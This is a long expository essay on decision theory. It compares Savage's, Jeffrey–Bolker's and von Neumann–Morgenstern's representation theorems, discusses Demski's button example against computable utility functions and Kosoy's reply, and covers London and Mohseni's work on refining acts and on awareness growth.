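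Savage called a small world of this kind a "pseudo-microcosm", and derived a formula for the probability Q that it produces. If h and g are two of its consequences and h is the better one, then for any event B

Q(B) = (expected gain from having h instead of g, counting only B) / (expected gain from having h instead of g).

In the example this is 4.5/7 = 9/14. Q agrees with the agent's real probability P only if the average gain from having h instead of g is the same given every event in the small world. P3 doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that the gain never change sign. Savage was somewhat surprised that the utilities are correct even when the probabilities are wrong, as with the swimmer's 7.

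He thought there was little risk of being misled in practice. The numbers drawn in a lottery, for example, seldom affect how much anyone would enjoy the prizes. But he couldn't find a usable test for telling a true microcosm from a false one, because the condition refers to the grand world, and he called this "ground for caution".

With Jeffrey's formula, a coarse description can't disagree with a fine one in this way. If the swimmer ignores cramp and considers only the lifeguard, every remaining proposition keeps its probability and desirability. But this advantage applies to numbers we already have. An observer who must infer them from her preferences is not much better off with Bolker's theorem. We get Q from P by multiplying each event's probability by the relative value of the swim there, which is 9/7 with a lifeguard and 5/7 without. The alternative probabilities that Bolker's theorem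 allows arise in the same way, through a factor that changes steadily with desirability, and the theorem leaves the choice between them open. Savage's theorem selects one of them by treating each consequence as equally valuable in every state, so it can select the wrong one if that is false.

### Where each theorem finds its comparisons

A theorem that turns a ranking into exact numbers needs many comparisons. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern get them from lotteries. They start with a set of outcomes and assume that the agent can rank all lotteries over them, with any probabilities. Suppose the cook is indifferent between a five-egg omelette and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of a six-egg omelette and a 20 per cent chance of none. If no omelette is worth 0 and a six-egg omelette is worth 10, the five-egg omelette is worth 8. The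 outcomes never need to be divided, because the probabilities vary continuously.

Savage didn't want to assume any probabilities, so he got his comparisons by assuming instead that the agent can rank every function from states to consequences. The omelette problem has two states and six consequences, which gives 36 of these functions, although the cook can choose only three. Because 36 are too few to determine exact probabilities, Savage added the postulate P6, which the swimmer needed her coin to satisfy.

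P6 applies whenever an agent prefers one act to another. For any consequence, however good or bad, she must be able to divide the world into finitely many events such that changing either act to give that consequence on any one of these events would not change her preference. For example, a cook who is 80 per cent sure of the egg prefers the saucer, at 8.6, to the bowl, at 8. If a disaster worth −1,000 replaced the saucer's results whenever a fair coin landed heads eleven times in a row, the cook would lose about 0.49 and would still prefer the saucer. With only ten tosses, the loss would be 0.98 and the cook would prefer the bowl. Savage defends P6 with a similar argument about coins, and adds that the sequences of heads and tails need not be equally likely.

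The original table violates P6 because the cook can't divide its two states into small enough events. P6 requires every state to have probability zero. If a state had positive probability, the event containing it would be at least as likely as the state itself, whatever division the agent chose. So Savage also needs endless division, but only for states, and there can be as few as two consequences. "The egg is good and the first toss lands heads" and "the egg is good and the first toss lands tails" are different events that lead to the same six-egg omelette, still worth 10.

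| | What the agent ranks | What must divide without end |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann and Morgenstern | lotteries over outcomes | the scale of probabilities |
| Savage | functions from states to consequences | states |
| Bolker | propositions | every proposition, including descriptions of results |

All three theories therefore idealise the agent. Only Bolker's requires descriptions of results to be divisible too. In return, the agent never has to rank arrangements she thinks are impossible. Broome notes that the other theories may form a gamble by making fine weather tomorrow depend on a coin toss, although no coin can affect the weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that agents keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

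Savage's theory also needs constant acts, which produce the same consequence in every state. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu point out that one such act makes a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. The cook could perhaps imagine such a miracle, but the theory requires the cook to rank it alongside the real options. Gaifman and Liu say that Jeffrey's theory avoids constant acts but has serious problems of its own, which they don't discuss.

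### In defence of final outcomes

We can answer Broome's objection by saying that we can stop dividing propositions once everything the agent cares about is settled, because Savage's states have to settle only what is relevant. If the swimmer doesn't care which leg gets cramp, the modeller has no reason to distinguish left from right.

This defence is compatible with Bolker's theorem. A proposition in an atomless algebra can have a utility that is independent of beliefs, although Broome says that none does. One example comes from the agent described earlier, who cares only about the first of an endless series of coin tosses and values heads at 1 and tails at 0. She can keep dividing "the first toss lands heads" by the later tosses, but every part is worth exactly 1 to her, so the average is 1 whatever she believes about those tosses. In a suitable complete algebra, her preferences satisfy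 all of Bolker's axioms, and this proposition still serves as a final outcome. The absence of atoms ensures that every proposition has smaller parts, but not that an agent values the parts differently. Bolker's theory can therefore accommodate final outcomes, although, unlike Savage's, it doesn't depend on them.

Bradley sees no reason to think that people have preferences like this. He observes that most of us want wealth, good looks and health, but not if they would make others envious enough to kill us. He argues that even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs. These examples make his claim plausible but don't prove it, and a modeller could reply that the remaining dependence on beliefs is often too slight to matter.

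A more serious problem is that Savage's consequences must have the same value in every state and be possible in every state, and these demands conflict. In Bradley's example, a table for a decision about health insurance might list incomes as consequences and good or poor health as states. But a given income may be worth more to someone who is ill and has to pay for help, or less to someone who is too ill to enjoy it. If we put health into the consequence, as in "full income and good health", that consequence can't occur in the state of poor health, but Savage's theory requires functions that assign every consequence to every state. The more specific we make a consequence in order to fix its value, the fewer states it fits. Jeffrey's theory avoids this conflict because income and health are both propositions and can be combined freely. Bradley counts this strongly in its favour, since he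 wants a decision theory that lets people describe their problems in whatever way they find useful.

Gaifman and Liu relieve some of this pressure. They prove that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent isn't indifferent between them. Let one give the cook nothing in every state and the other ten pounds in every state, and let these be worth 0 and 1. A five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash occurs only when the egg is rotten, which we suppose has probability 0.2. Now compare two acts:

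- The cook gets this omelette if the egg is rotten, and nothing otherwise.
- The cook gets ten pounds if the egg is rotten and a coin lands in some specified way, and nothing otherwise.

If the cook is indifferent when the event that brings the ten pounds has probability 0.14, the omelette is worth 0.14/0.2 = 0.7. The cook never has to imagine this omelette in a state where it couldn't occur.

The method covers acts with finitely many possible consequences, which Gaifman and Liu regard as all that a theory of decision needs. They also show that Savage's theory doesn't need infinite disjunctions of events. They start from a suitable finite model and split its states repeatedly until P6 holds, and the resulting algebra is only countable. Their theorem removes the miraculous omelettes, but it doesn't answer Broome's objection to the swim, because each consequence still has one fixed value wherever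 it occurs.

Broome suggests complete possible worlds as plausible final outcomes. A complete world settles whether the swimmer gets cramp, whether she drowns and everything that follows, so no further belief about what happens could change its value. (Bradley points out that people can also be uncertain how good a given result would be, and a full description of events might not settle that.) But complete worlds fit badly into Savage's theory, because each one also settles whether the egg is rotten and how every coin lands. It can therefore occur in only one state, so no constant act can produce it.

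Gaifman and Liu's method also cannot assign a utility to a complete world, because it works only for consequences that some act produces with positive probability. Under P6, each individual state has probability zero, and so does any world that can occur in only one state. A world can still inherit the utility that the theorem assigns to a less specific consequence, such as the six-egg omelette the cook eats in it.

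## A button that can always be pressed later: preferences that cannot be computed from worlds

A complete world settles every proposition, so its description may never end. This is a problem for an agent that has to value worlds before it can value anything else. Demski made this problem central to his case in 2020, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He argues there against a view he calls "reductive utility", which has three tenets:

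- The worlds an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
- A function that assigns a number to each world represents the agent's preferences.
- That function is computable.

On this view, a world is a list of basic facts, such as the positions of particles, and everything else has to follow from that list. If an agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski concedes that he hasn't seen anyone defend the whole view in writing and may be attacking a straw man, though he expects many people to hold a good part of it. The third tenet, that the utility function is computable, is attractive because an agent that uses the function in its calculations apparently needs to be able to calculate it.

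### What a program can read before it answers

Suppose each world is written as an unending string of 0s and 1s. The utility function is computable if there is a single program that, given any world and any margin of error, such as 0.01, always stops and prints a number within that margin of the world's utility.

A program that stops has taken finitely many steps, so it has read only finitely many digits. It would print the same number for every other world that starts with those digits, so all these worlds must have utilities within 0.02 of one another. A computable utility function is therefore continuous, meaning that worlds that agree for long enough have nearly equal utilities. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, calls the general result, that all computable functions are continuous, a fundamental theorem of computable analysis. The converse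 is false, since a function that gives every world the same uncomputable number is continuous but not computable.

Some utilities on infinite sequences pass this test easily. If a head on toss n is worth 1/2ⁿ, as in an earlier example, then all the tosses after the tenth can together add at most 1/1024. A program can read the first ten tosses, add up the values of the heads and stop.

### Ten for pressing, minus ten for never

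In Demski's counterexample, an agent has a button and can wait as long as it likes to press it. The outcome is worth 10 if the agent ever presses the button, no matter how late, and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as a string with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for each day with one.

No program can compute this utility. If the string contains a 1, a program can read until it reaches the 1 and then print 10. But if the string is all 0s, the program has to print something close to −10 after reading finitely many of them. It would then print the same number for a world in which the first press comes later, and that number would be wrong by about 20. If it keeps reading to avoid this mistake, it never stops on the string of all 0s.

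*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines a utility function as computable if a program can produce lower and upper bounds on the utility from the digits read so far, and both bounds approach the true utility as it reads more. Here the lower bound can start at −10 and jump to 10 when a 1 appears. But if the button is never pressed, the true utility is −10, while the upper bound has to stay at 10 after any number of 0s because a press could still come. The utility is therefore not computable. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call a function "lower semicomputable" if a program can approximate it from below, as it can here.

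Demski replies that the agent never has to evaluate a whole world. It needs only the desirabilities of the propositions it considers, which it can update as days pass. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and 1/2ⁿ⁺² to first pressing it on day n, starting from day 0 (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on). After n days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, compared with 1/2 for never. The chance of an eventual press is therefore 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), and the desirability of the agent's situation is 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10.

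| Days without a press | Chance of an eventual press | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

The agent can calculate every value it needs from this short formula. On day 0, pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth −3.33, so it presses at once. As Demski notes, any doubt about pressing later is enough to produce this result. If the agent were certain that it would press later, waiting would also be worth 10. It could then put off pressing every day, always sure that it would press eventually, and never press. Its beliefs would be coherent but false. Demski doesn't claim that moving to propositions solves this problem, known as the procrastination paradox.

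The agent's preferences also satisfy Bolker's continuity axiom, even though its utility function on worlds is discontinuous. As n grows, the propositions "no press in the first n days" narrow down to "never", and their desirabilities approach −10, the desirability of "never". A world whose first press comes on day 1,000 is still worth 10, however closely it resembles the world without a press, but worlds with such a late first press have so little probability that they hardly affect the average.

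### A random program presses the button

The calculation works because the probabilities follow a simple pattern. In a review below *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, questions how often this will happen. In her example, someone at the beginning of time chooses a random computer program by tossing a fair coin for each digit of its code until the digits form a complete program. The program then runs one step a day. If it halts after n steps, the button goes down on day n, and if it runs forever, the button never goes down.

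We can easily simulate this process by tossing the coins and running the program. We can also calculate the probability of a press within the first n days. If the program reads at most one digit of its code per step, there are only 2ⁿ strings to try.

The probability that a press ever comes is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant. No program can calculate this number to arbitrary precision. To see why, suppose we knew that it was between 0.700 and 0.701. We could run all programs side by side until those that had halted had a total probability above 0.700. The programs that halted after that would have a total probability below 0.001. But a program with nine binary digits has a probability of 1/512, or about 0.002, so any program with nine digits or fewer that was still running would never halt. Tighter bounds would settle the question for longer programs,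 so a program that could make the bounds as tight as we liked would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

If h is the probability that a press ever comes, the desirability of the agent's prospects is 20h − 10, which is also uncomputable. Waiting doesn't make it computable. Let hₙ be the computable probability of a press within the first n days. After n days without a press, the chance of a later one is (h − hₙ)/(1 − hₙ), and anyone who could calculate this chance could also calculate h.

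The agent may need to know h in order to choose. Suppose someone offers to replace its prospects with a sure result worth x. If the prospects are better than x, the agent can prove it by running programs for long enough. But no single program can give the right answer for every x, because such a program would determine h.

Moving from worlds to propositions therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can calculate its values. A computable utility function guarantees this for propositions about finitely many days, provided that their probabilities are computable and positive. For any margin of error, the days after some point change the utility by less than that margin, so a program can average over the finitely many strings that end there. With the button, the agent can calculate its values under Demski's probabilities but not under Kosoy's. Demski has shown that an uncomputable utility can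 have computable expectations, but Kosoy is right that we can't infer from one convenient example how often this happens.

The uncomputable number in Kosoy's example is a probability, so, as Demski could point out, an agent that didn't care about the button couldn't calculate it either. But that agent wouldn't need to. The problem arises because the agent in the example cares about an infinite disjunction, "a press on day 0, or on day 1, or on day 2, and so on". Demski hopes to handle hard cases with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, but Kosoy is unconvinced.

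### Whether anyone needs such a utility

Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. She distrusts generalisation for its own sake, and points out that researchers don't yet thoroughly understand rational agents with computable utilities. There are also practical reasons to avoid discontinuous utilities.

An agent with a discontinuous utility may have no best plan. Suppose waiting brings a small benefit, so that a first press on day n is worth 10 − 1/2ⁿ, while never pressing is still worth −10. Pressing on day 0 is worth 9, on day 1 it is worth 9.5, and on day 2 it is worth 9.75. Pressing a day later is always better, but never pressing is the worst plan. If the utility were continuous, never pressing would be worth 10, the limit of the other values, and would be the best plan. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI, an idealised learning agent that maximises reward, to other utility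 functions on infinite histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists when the utility is continuous, and note that there is often none when the agent's goal depends on events that no finite history can settle.

Discontinuous goals can also be impossible to learn to achieve. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) consider agents that learn by trial and error in an unknown environment. They prove that if the goal is continuous, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of trials that it can fix without knowing how the environment works. This is possible because the algorithm can ignore everything after some finite number of steps. If the goal is also computable, the amount of computation is limited in the same way. They had already proved that no such algorithm exists for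 goals with no time limit in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "eventually" and "always".

The button shows how learning can fail. Suppose the agent has to choose between two rooms and can't leave the one it chooses. In one room, a faulty switch has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button each day, so it will almost certainly do so eventually. In the other, nothing ever presses it. One choice is therefore worth 10 and the other −10. If the agent can first practise in both rooms for a thousand days, it will probably see no press in either and have to guess. Longer practice doesn't solve the problem, since for any fixed number of days, the daily chance of a press could be so small that the agent would probably still see nothing. If the value of a press faded with time, a switch this slow would be worth hardly more than no switch, and the agent would lose little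 by guessing wrong.

These are good reasons not to give a machine such a goal if a continuous one would do, but they don't show that the preference is irrational. A person may sincerely want a promise kept one day, however late. Yang and colleagues also say that continuity is sufficient for learning but not necessary, so their result doesn't rule out every discontinuous goal.

Kosoy's side could suggest replacing the agent's utility with a computable one that counts only presses in the first twenty days. Under Demski's probabilities, this lowers the desirability of the agent's prospects by only about 0.00001, and the agent still presses on day 0. But the substitute misdescribes what the agent wants, because it lowers the desirability of "the first press comes on day 30" from 10 to −10.

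### What the example depends on

In a later comment on his post, Demski writes that he had wanted to make three separate points but set up a "false dichotomy" instead. The first is that we can assign beliefs directly to propositions, without worlds. The second is that we can do the same with utilities. The third is that an uncomputable underlying function on worlds is less strange if utilities are coherent expectations for propositions.

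The button supports the third point. It has nothing to do with whether worlds are physical configurations, since the strings record days rather than particles. That question matters more when an agent's concepts change. The button doesn't require us to give up worlds either. The post grants that ordinary probability theory, which starts with worlds, could also require only that an agent be able to evaluate propositions. We can still give each world a utility of 10 or −10 and treat the desirabilities in the table as ordinary conditional expectations. Someone can therefore accept the first two tenets of reductive utility and reject only the third.

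Real agents compute, but Lopez-Wild's theorem about computable preferences doesn't establish the third tenet for the agent with the button, because the theorem doesn't apply to that agent. The theorem is a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, in which an agent whose preferences between gambles are computable in a certain sense must have a computable utility on outcomes. This sense of "computable" includes continuity. If the agent ranks one gamble above another, it must keep that ranking when either gamble is replaced by one sufficiently close to it. The agent with the button violates this condition. It prefers an even chance of pressing today or never pressing to the certainty of never pressing. But the certainty of pressing on day n gets closer to the certainty of never pressing as n grows, and the agent prefers each of these late presses to the even chance.

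The agent can still compute a ranking of these options if it receives them as short descriptions, such as "first press on day 1,000" or "never". A program can easily assign 10 to the first and −10 to the second. It fails only when it has to recognise "never" from an endless string of 0s. Whether the program succeeds therefore depends on the form in which it receives the options, and theories with worlds can use short descriptions just as Jeffrey's can.

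The example doesn't need an atomless algebra either. If the agent distinguishes only the day of the first press, its atoms are "day 0", "day 1", "day 2" and so on, and "never". Each atom has positive probability under Demski's probabilities, and every proposition is a disjunction of atoms. Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to this algebra, but the agent already has probabilities and desirabilities, so it doesn't need the theorem.

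We can remove the atoms by adding an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses that are independent of the button and that the agent doesn't care about. In a suitable complete algebra, every proposition then divides further, but the desirabilities in the table stay the same. The utility on worlds also remains uncomputable, even if we can change it on any set of worlds with probability zero, because the worlds where the button is never pressed have a total probability of 1/2. Removing the atoms therefore doesn't change what this agent can compute.

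## The arborist and the baker: an agent who draws new distinctions

The agent with the button knows from the start which distinctions matter to it, whereas people often discover late which ones matter to them. London and Mohseni use Jeffrey's theory to model an agent who finds that a proposition she already ranks has parts she values differently.

An arborist and a baker discover a rare orange in the wild, and both claim it. At first they see only two options: dividing the orange somehow, or fighting for all of it and risking getting none. Both are indifferent between these options, and their utilities add up to zero, so it looks as if neither can gain except at the other's expense. Then they reconsider. The arborist wants the seeds, to grow more of a rare tree, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. "They divide the orange" covers two possibilities that neither had distinguished. The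 utilities are only for illustration, and the example ignores cutting the orange in half.

| | Arborist | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| they fight over the orange | 0 | 0 |
| they divide the orange | 0 | 0 |
| seeds to the arborist, rind to the baker | 6 | 6 |
| rind to the arborist, seeds to the baker | −6 | −6 |

If both people think the two divisions are equally likely, the old utility of 0 is the average of 6 and −6. Because it is an average, one division can be better than 0 only if the other is worse.

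### Refining an act

London and Mohseni begin with a complete atomless algebra, which contains every distinction the agent could ever draw. At any time, she uses a smaller algebra inside it. The arborist's first algebra has two atoms, "divide" and "fight", and four propositions. Her second has three atoms and eight propositions.

A binary refinement takes one act, A, off her list of acts and replaces it with two more specific ones, A ∧ B₁ and A ∧ B₂. B₁ and B₂ are propositions that she had not considered before, and if A is true then exactly one of them is. A series of binary refinements can produce a division into any finite number of parts. Let u₁ and u₂ be the desirabilities of the two new acts (London and Mohseni call them utilities), and let q be the probability of B₁ given A. Before she refines A, the agent doesn't know what these three numbers will be, but she has a probability distribution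 over them. The Refinement Reflection Principle requires that

des(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂],

where des(A) is the present desirability of A and E is the expected value under her distribution. If she expected to value A at 8 after thinking about it, she would have no good reason to value it at 10 now.

The reflection principle resembles averaging, but averaging connects the values of a proposition and its parts at one time, while reflection connects an agent's present values with her later ones, which may differ. Suppose that A is worth 10 now and q will be 3/4. The agent thinks she is equally likely to end up valuing the parts at 13 and 5, which would make A worth 11, or at 11 and 3, which would make it worth 9. Her value for A will certainly change, but she can't predict in which direction.

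### The value of refining

The main theorem concerns an agent who refines one of her best acts. It assumes the reflection principle, that q is strictly between 0 and 1, and a condition that London and Mohseni call refinement uncertainty, which requires her distribution over the possible results to be continuous, so that u₁ and u₂ have no chance of being equal. Under these conditions, the expected desirability of her best act after refinement is strictly higher than the desirability of her best act before it.

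The larger of u₁ and u₂ is at least as great as their weighted average, and greater whenever the two differ. By the reflection principle, the expected value of that average is des(A), the value of her best current act. So the expected value of the better part is greater than des(A), and if both parts turn out worse than expected, she can still choose one of her other acts. The proof doesn't require a continuous distribution, as long as u₁ and u₂ have some chance of differing.

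Suppose the arborist has noticed that there may be two ways to divide the orange, but hasn't worked out what each is worth to her. Each could be worth anything from −6 to 6, with every value equally likely, and the two values are independent. If they divided the orange without further thought, the two divisions would be equally likely. Dividing and fighting are both worth 0 to her now. How much she gains from thinking depends on what she can choose afterwards.

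| What she can choose after refining | Expected desirability |
|---|---|
| nothing, because she has already agreed to an unexamined division | 0 |
| whether to divide or fight, but not how to divide | 1 |
| whether to divide or fight, and how to divide | 2.5 |

In the second row, she gains because she can fight if the two divisions turn out to be bad on average. This is the ordinary value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who is about to make a choice. The remaining 1.5 comes from her being able to pick the better division.

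The theorem therefore requires that the parts of an act also be acts. Many ways of dividing a proposition don't give anyone a choice. The swimmer in an earlier example can distinguish swimming with cramp from swimming without it, but she can't decide to swim without cramp. An atomless algebra guarantees that an act has more specific versions, but not that the agent can choose between them.

There is also a difficulty about q. In Jeffrey's theory agents assign probabilities to their own acts, so q is how likely the arborist thinks she is to end up with the first division if they divide the orange. If she already expects to examine both divisions and take the better one, the present desirability of dividing should include the benefit of that choice, so examining them adds nothing further. The theorem makes sense if des(A) is the value of doing A without examining it.

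Thinking also reduces the arborist's payoff. If the reduction is 1, she still expects to come out 1.5 ahead. London and Mohseni consider an agent who can go on refining and loses a fixed amount at each step, while the expected gain from each step shrinks towards zero. Her best policy is to continue only as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss, so she will stop after finitely many steps. If she started with a finite algebra, she will end with one too, and she has a good reason not to divide its atoms further.

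Refinement can even help someone who cannot weigh her values against one another. Suppose that telling a friend the truth scores 8 for honesty and 2 for compassion, while lying scores 2 and 6. She then realises that she could tell the truth bluntly or gently. Both score 8 for honesty, but bluntness scores −3 for compassion and gentleness scores 7. If she was equally likely to do either, the average compassion score for telling the truth is still 2. Telling the truth gently scores higher than lying on both values, so she can choose it without weighing honesty against compassion. London and Mohseni show that such a discovery is possible under fairly mild conditions, though not guaranteed.

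The arborist and the baker must still agree on how to divide the orange, since neither can choose a division alone. London and Mohseni model such cases with Nash bargaining, in which the parties agree on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. Suppose the arborist values all the seeds at 8 and all the rind at 2, the baker values them the other way round, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. If they can only share the whole fruit in some proportion, they split it equally and get 5 each. If they can allocate seeds and rind separately, they get 8 each, and the product rises from 25 to 64. If both valued the seeds at 8 and the rind at 2, separating them would gain nothing. London and Mohseni also argue that refinement can turn zero-sum games into ones where both players gain, but they exclude games like chess and poker, whose rules keep them zero-sum whatever new moves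 the players think of.

### Probability times utility

In one formula for the gain from refinement, London and Mohseni compare acts by the value measure v, which is probability times utility. Their theorem and its proof instead use utility alone, which is the correct way to compare acts.

Suppose act A has probability 0.4 and desirability 10, so v is 4. A divides into one part with probability 0.3 and desirability 12, for which v is 3.6, and another with probability 0.1 and desirability 4, for which v is 0.4. The first part is more desirable than A but has a lower v because it is less probable. A rival act with probability 0.6 and desirability 9 would have a v of 5.4, higher than that of A or either part, partly because the agent already expects to do it.

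Comparisons by v also depend on where we set the zero of the desirability scale. If we subtract 20 from every desirability, the agent's preferences stay the same, but the parts are now worth −8 and −16. Their scores become −2.4 and −1.6, so the worse part now scores higher. The value measure is therefore a poor guide to which proposition an agent should make true.

### What old preferences leave open

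Suppose that a proposition A is an atom of the agent's algebra and has desirability 10. She now divides it into two parts and thinks the first three times as likely as the second. If reflection changes neither the probability nor the desirability of A, the desirabilities x and y of the parts have to satisfy

(3x + y)/4 = 10.

Values of 10 and 10 fit, and so do 12 and 4, or 8 and 16. With the first pair, the new distinction doesn't matter to her. With the second, she prefers the likelier part, and with the third, the less likely one.

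Her old preferences don't determine which of these cases holds. Every proposition in her old algebra includes either the whole of A or none of it, so its probability and desirability are the same whichever pair we choose. With any of these pairs, she can also extend her preferences to an atomless algebra without breaking any of Bolker's axioms. Requiring that her preferences be extendible therefore ensures that she has some coherent way to continue, but doesn't determine which one she should take. If she hasn't settled the odds of the two parts either, averaging requires only that both be worth 10 or that one be worth more than 10 and the other less.

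We should expect this if values come from thinking about particular things. The arborist has to consider what she would do with the seeds, and no axiom of coherence can replace that thinking.

### Growing awareness and old odds

Philosophers and economists call such changes awareness growth. London and Mohseni credit Bradley with distinguishing refinement, which divides propositions the agent already has, from expansion, which adds possibilities she had left out altogether. Expansion occurs, for example, when it occurs to the arborist that a park warden might confiscate the orange. Both differ from ordinary learning, in which an agent rules out possibilities she was already considering.

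The economists Edi Karni and Vierø (2012) proposed a rule for both kinds, known as reverse Bayesianism. For any two old propositions E and F that have positive probability,

P₁(E)/P₁(F) = P₀(E)/P₀(F),

where P₀ is the agent's probability before the change and P₁ her probability after it. Suppose the arborist thought dividing the orange twice as likely as fighting over it, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If she now gives confiscation a probability of 0.1, the others drop to 0.6 and 0.3, which are still two to one. The rule gets its name because it runs ordinary updating backwards. If she later learned that nobody would confiscate the orange, she would return to 2/3 and 1/3.

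Karni and Vierø derive their rule from preferences. One of their axioms states that an agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts she is considering. The consequences in these lotteries keep their values when her awareness grows. The axiom suits someone who learns of new acts or new results, but the arborist's difficulty is that she discovers that one result, "they divide the orange", contains two that she values differently.

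London and Mohseni don't require old odds to stay fixed. In their model, refining A can change its probability relative to other propositions, but the agent can't expect it to change in a particular direction. They have good reason to allow such changes, because the arborist's acts have probabilities too. Once she and the baker have found a division that suits both, she should think dividing much more likely than before. But in the earlier numerical example, she can predict this increase. The better division has a 3/4 chance of being worth more than fighting, so if she will be free to choose it, she should expect the probability of dividing to end up at 3/4 on average. If that probability is 1/2 now, she expects it to rise, which the model doesn't allow. Her current probability must already take into account the thinking she plans to do.

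Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, because becoming aware of something new can rightly change how likely old propositions seem. Suppose the baker thinks the orange equally likely to be bitter or sweet. Then, for the first time, he distinguishes thick rinds from thin ones. He remembers how deeply his thumb sank into the peel, and concludes that the rind is thick. If 60 per cent of bitter oranges and 20 per cent of sweet ones have thick rinds, he should now think bitter three times as likely as sweet.

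A defender can divide this change into two steps. First the baker refines his propositions and keeps the old odds, which gives "bitter with a thick rind" a probability of 0.3 and "sweet with a thick rind" 0.1. Then he updates in the ordinary way on the fact that the rind is thick, and the odds become three to one. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a general theory of this kind, in which reverse Bayesianism is the special case where the second step changes nothing. The defence is fair when we can say independently what the agent learned. Otherwise it is too permissive, because we can get any new odds between bitter and sweet by inventing suitable evidence. For instance, evidence that is ten times as likely given bitter as given sweet multiplies the odds of bitter to sweet by ten.

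Some agents also know that there are things they haven't thought of. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) model agents who can reason about their own unawareness. A discovery can make such an agent more uncertain, because she doesn't yet know how to interpret the new propositions, but it can also reduce her uncertainty, because she learns something about what she had been missing. So even without a remembered thumbprint, finding a new distinction may be evidence.

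Expansion causes a further problem. Suppose the arborist considers only herself and the baker as possible owners of the orange, and gives each a probability of 1/2. She knows that the baker wants the rind and that she doesn't, so for her "the baker gets it" and "someone who wants the rind gets it" are the same proposition. Then she remembers that a perfumer, who also wants the rind, lives nearby. The second proposition is now wider than the first, so they can't both stay as likely as "the arborist gets it", and the rule doesn't determine which should.

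Anna Mahtani argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction of Bradley's version of the rule gives the right results. She proposes attending instead to the attitudes that agents are disposed to have towards propositions they are unaware of. On a view like this, the arborist may have been disposed to value the seeds all along, so that 12 and 4 were the right numbers before she thought of the distinction. But an observer couldn't find those dispositions in her ranking of the propositions she had considered.

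Steele and Stefánsson propose principles about expectations instead. One, awareness reflection, requires an agent's present probability for a proposition to equal the probability she expects to have after any growth in awareness she anticipates. Another requires her not to expect her preferences to change. London and Mohseni's reflection principle applies the first requirement to utility. These principles fit the arborist better than fixed odds do. Before she thinks about the orange, she can be almost certain that she will stop being indifferent between unexamined division and fighting, without expecting to favour either in particular.

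Such expectations are harder to form when someone else chooses what she becomes aware of. If the baker is the first to mention the rind, the arborist should ask why. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that another player may have revealed new possibilities on purpose, which could be an argument against reverse Bayesianism in strategic settings. It applies the rule only to possibilities that the newly informed player can't rule out after considering the other's incentives. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* raises a similar worry about agents who stick to the plan that looked best from their original point of view. If they revise that point of view whenever they think of something new, others may exploit them by choosing what to bring to their attention. The post defines one condition for being optimal in advance and another for being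 safe from exploitation, and shows that agents with growing awareness can't always satisfy both.

### The agent's algebra and the modeller's

London and Mohseni consider atomless algebras ideal for modelling refinement, because the agent can always divide her propositions again. This makes the theory attractive to anyone who thinks our concepts are unfinished. But if the agent has drawn only finitely many distinctions, the algebra she uses at each stage is finite and therefore has atoms.

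So we can't use Bolker's theorem to work out what the arborist believes at any stage. Her first ranking doesn't determine the probability of dividing, just as the civil servant's ranking of two cities didn't determine hers. London and Mohseni instead give the arborist a probability and a utility at each stage. Their main theorem concerns one refinement, so the modeller's algebra needs only one more atom than the arborist's. For ten binary refinements starting from two atoms, twelve atoms are enough. The modeller needs an atomless algebra only to avoid deciding in advance where refinement will end. London and Mohseni also conjecture that similar results hold in Savage's framework and in von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

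A critic could object that this algebra brings back the complete viewpoint the theory was supposed to avoid. The agent may not have thought of the difference between seeds and rind, but the modeller has already included it, along with every other distinction the agent will ever draw. Jeffrey's theory isn't the only one with this feature. Hammond (2024) notes that theories of unawareness typically refer to a universal space of states, and he studies decision trees that grow in ways nobody can model accurately in full detail.

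One reply is that the modeller's algebra represents only that every description can be refined further. It contains all the distinctions the agent will draw, but no proposition in it settles all of them, just as a list of all the whole numbers has no largest number. The modeller also doesn't have to say which of the present propositions the agent will divide next, or what the parts will be worth.

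The reply succeeds if we use the algebra only as a supply of distinctions. We can then build it by collecting every proposition in any of the agent's own algebras. If each atom eventually divides, the collection has the same structure as the algebra of propositions about finitely many coin tosses, and we never have to refer to anything beyond some finite stage. However, like the coin algebra, the collection isn't complete, so we can't apply Bolker's theorem to it. We also have to leave out expansion, which adds possibilities outside the agent's old ⊤, and assume that her concepts divide when they change and never simply fail.

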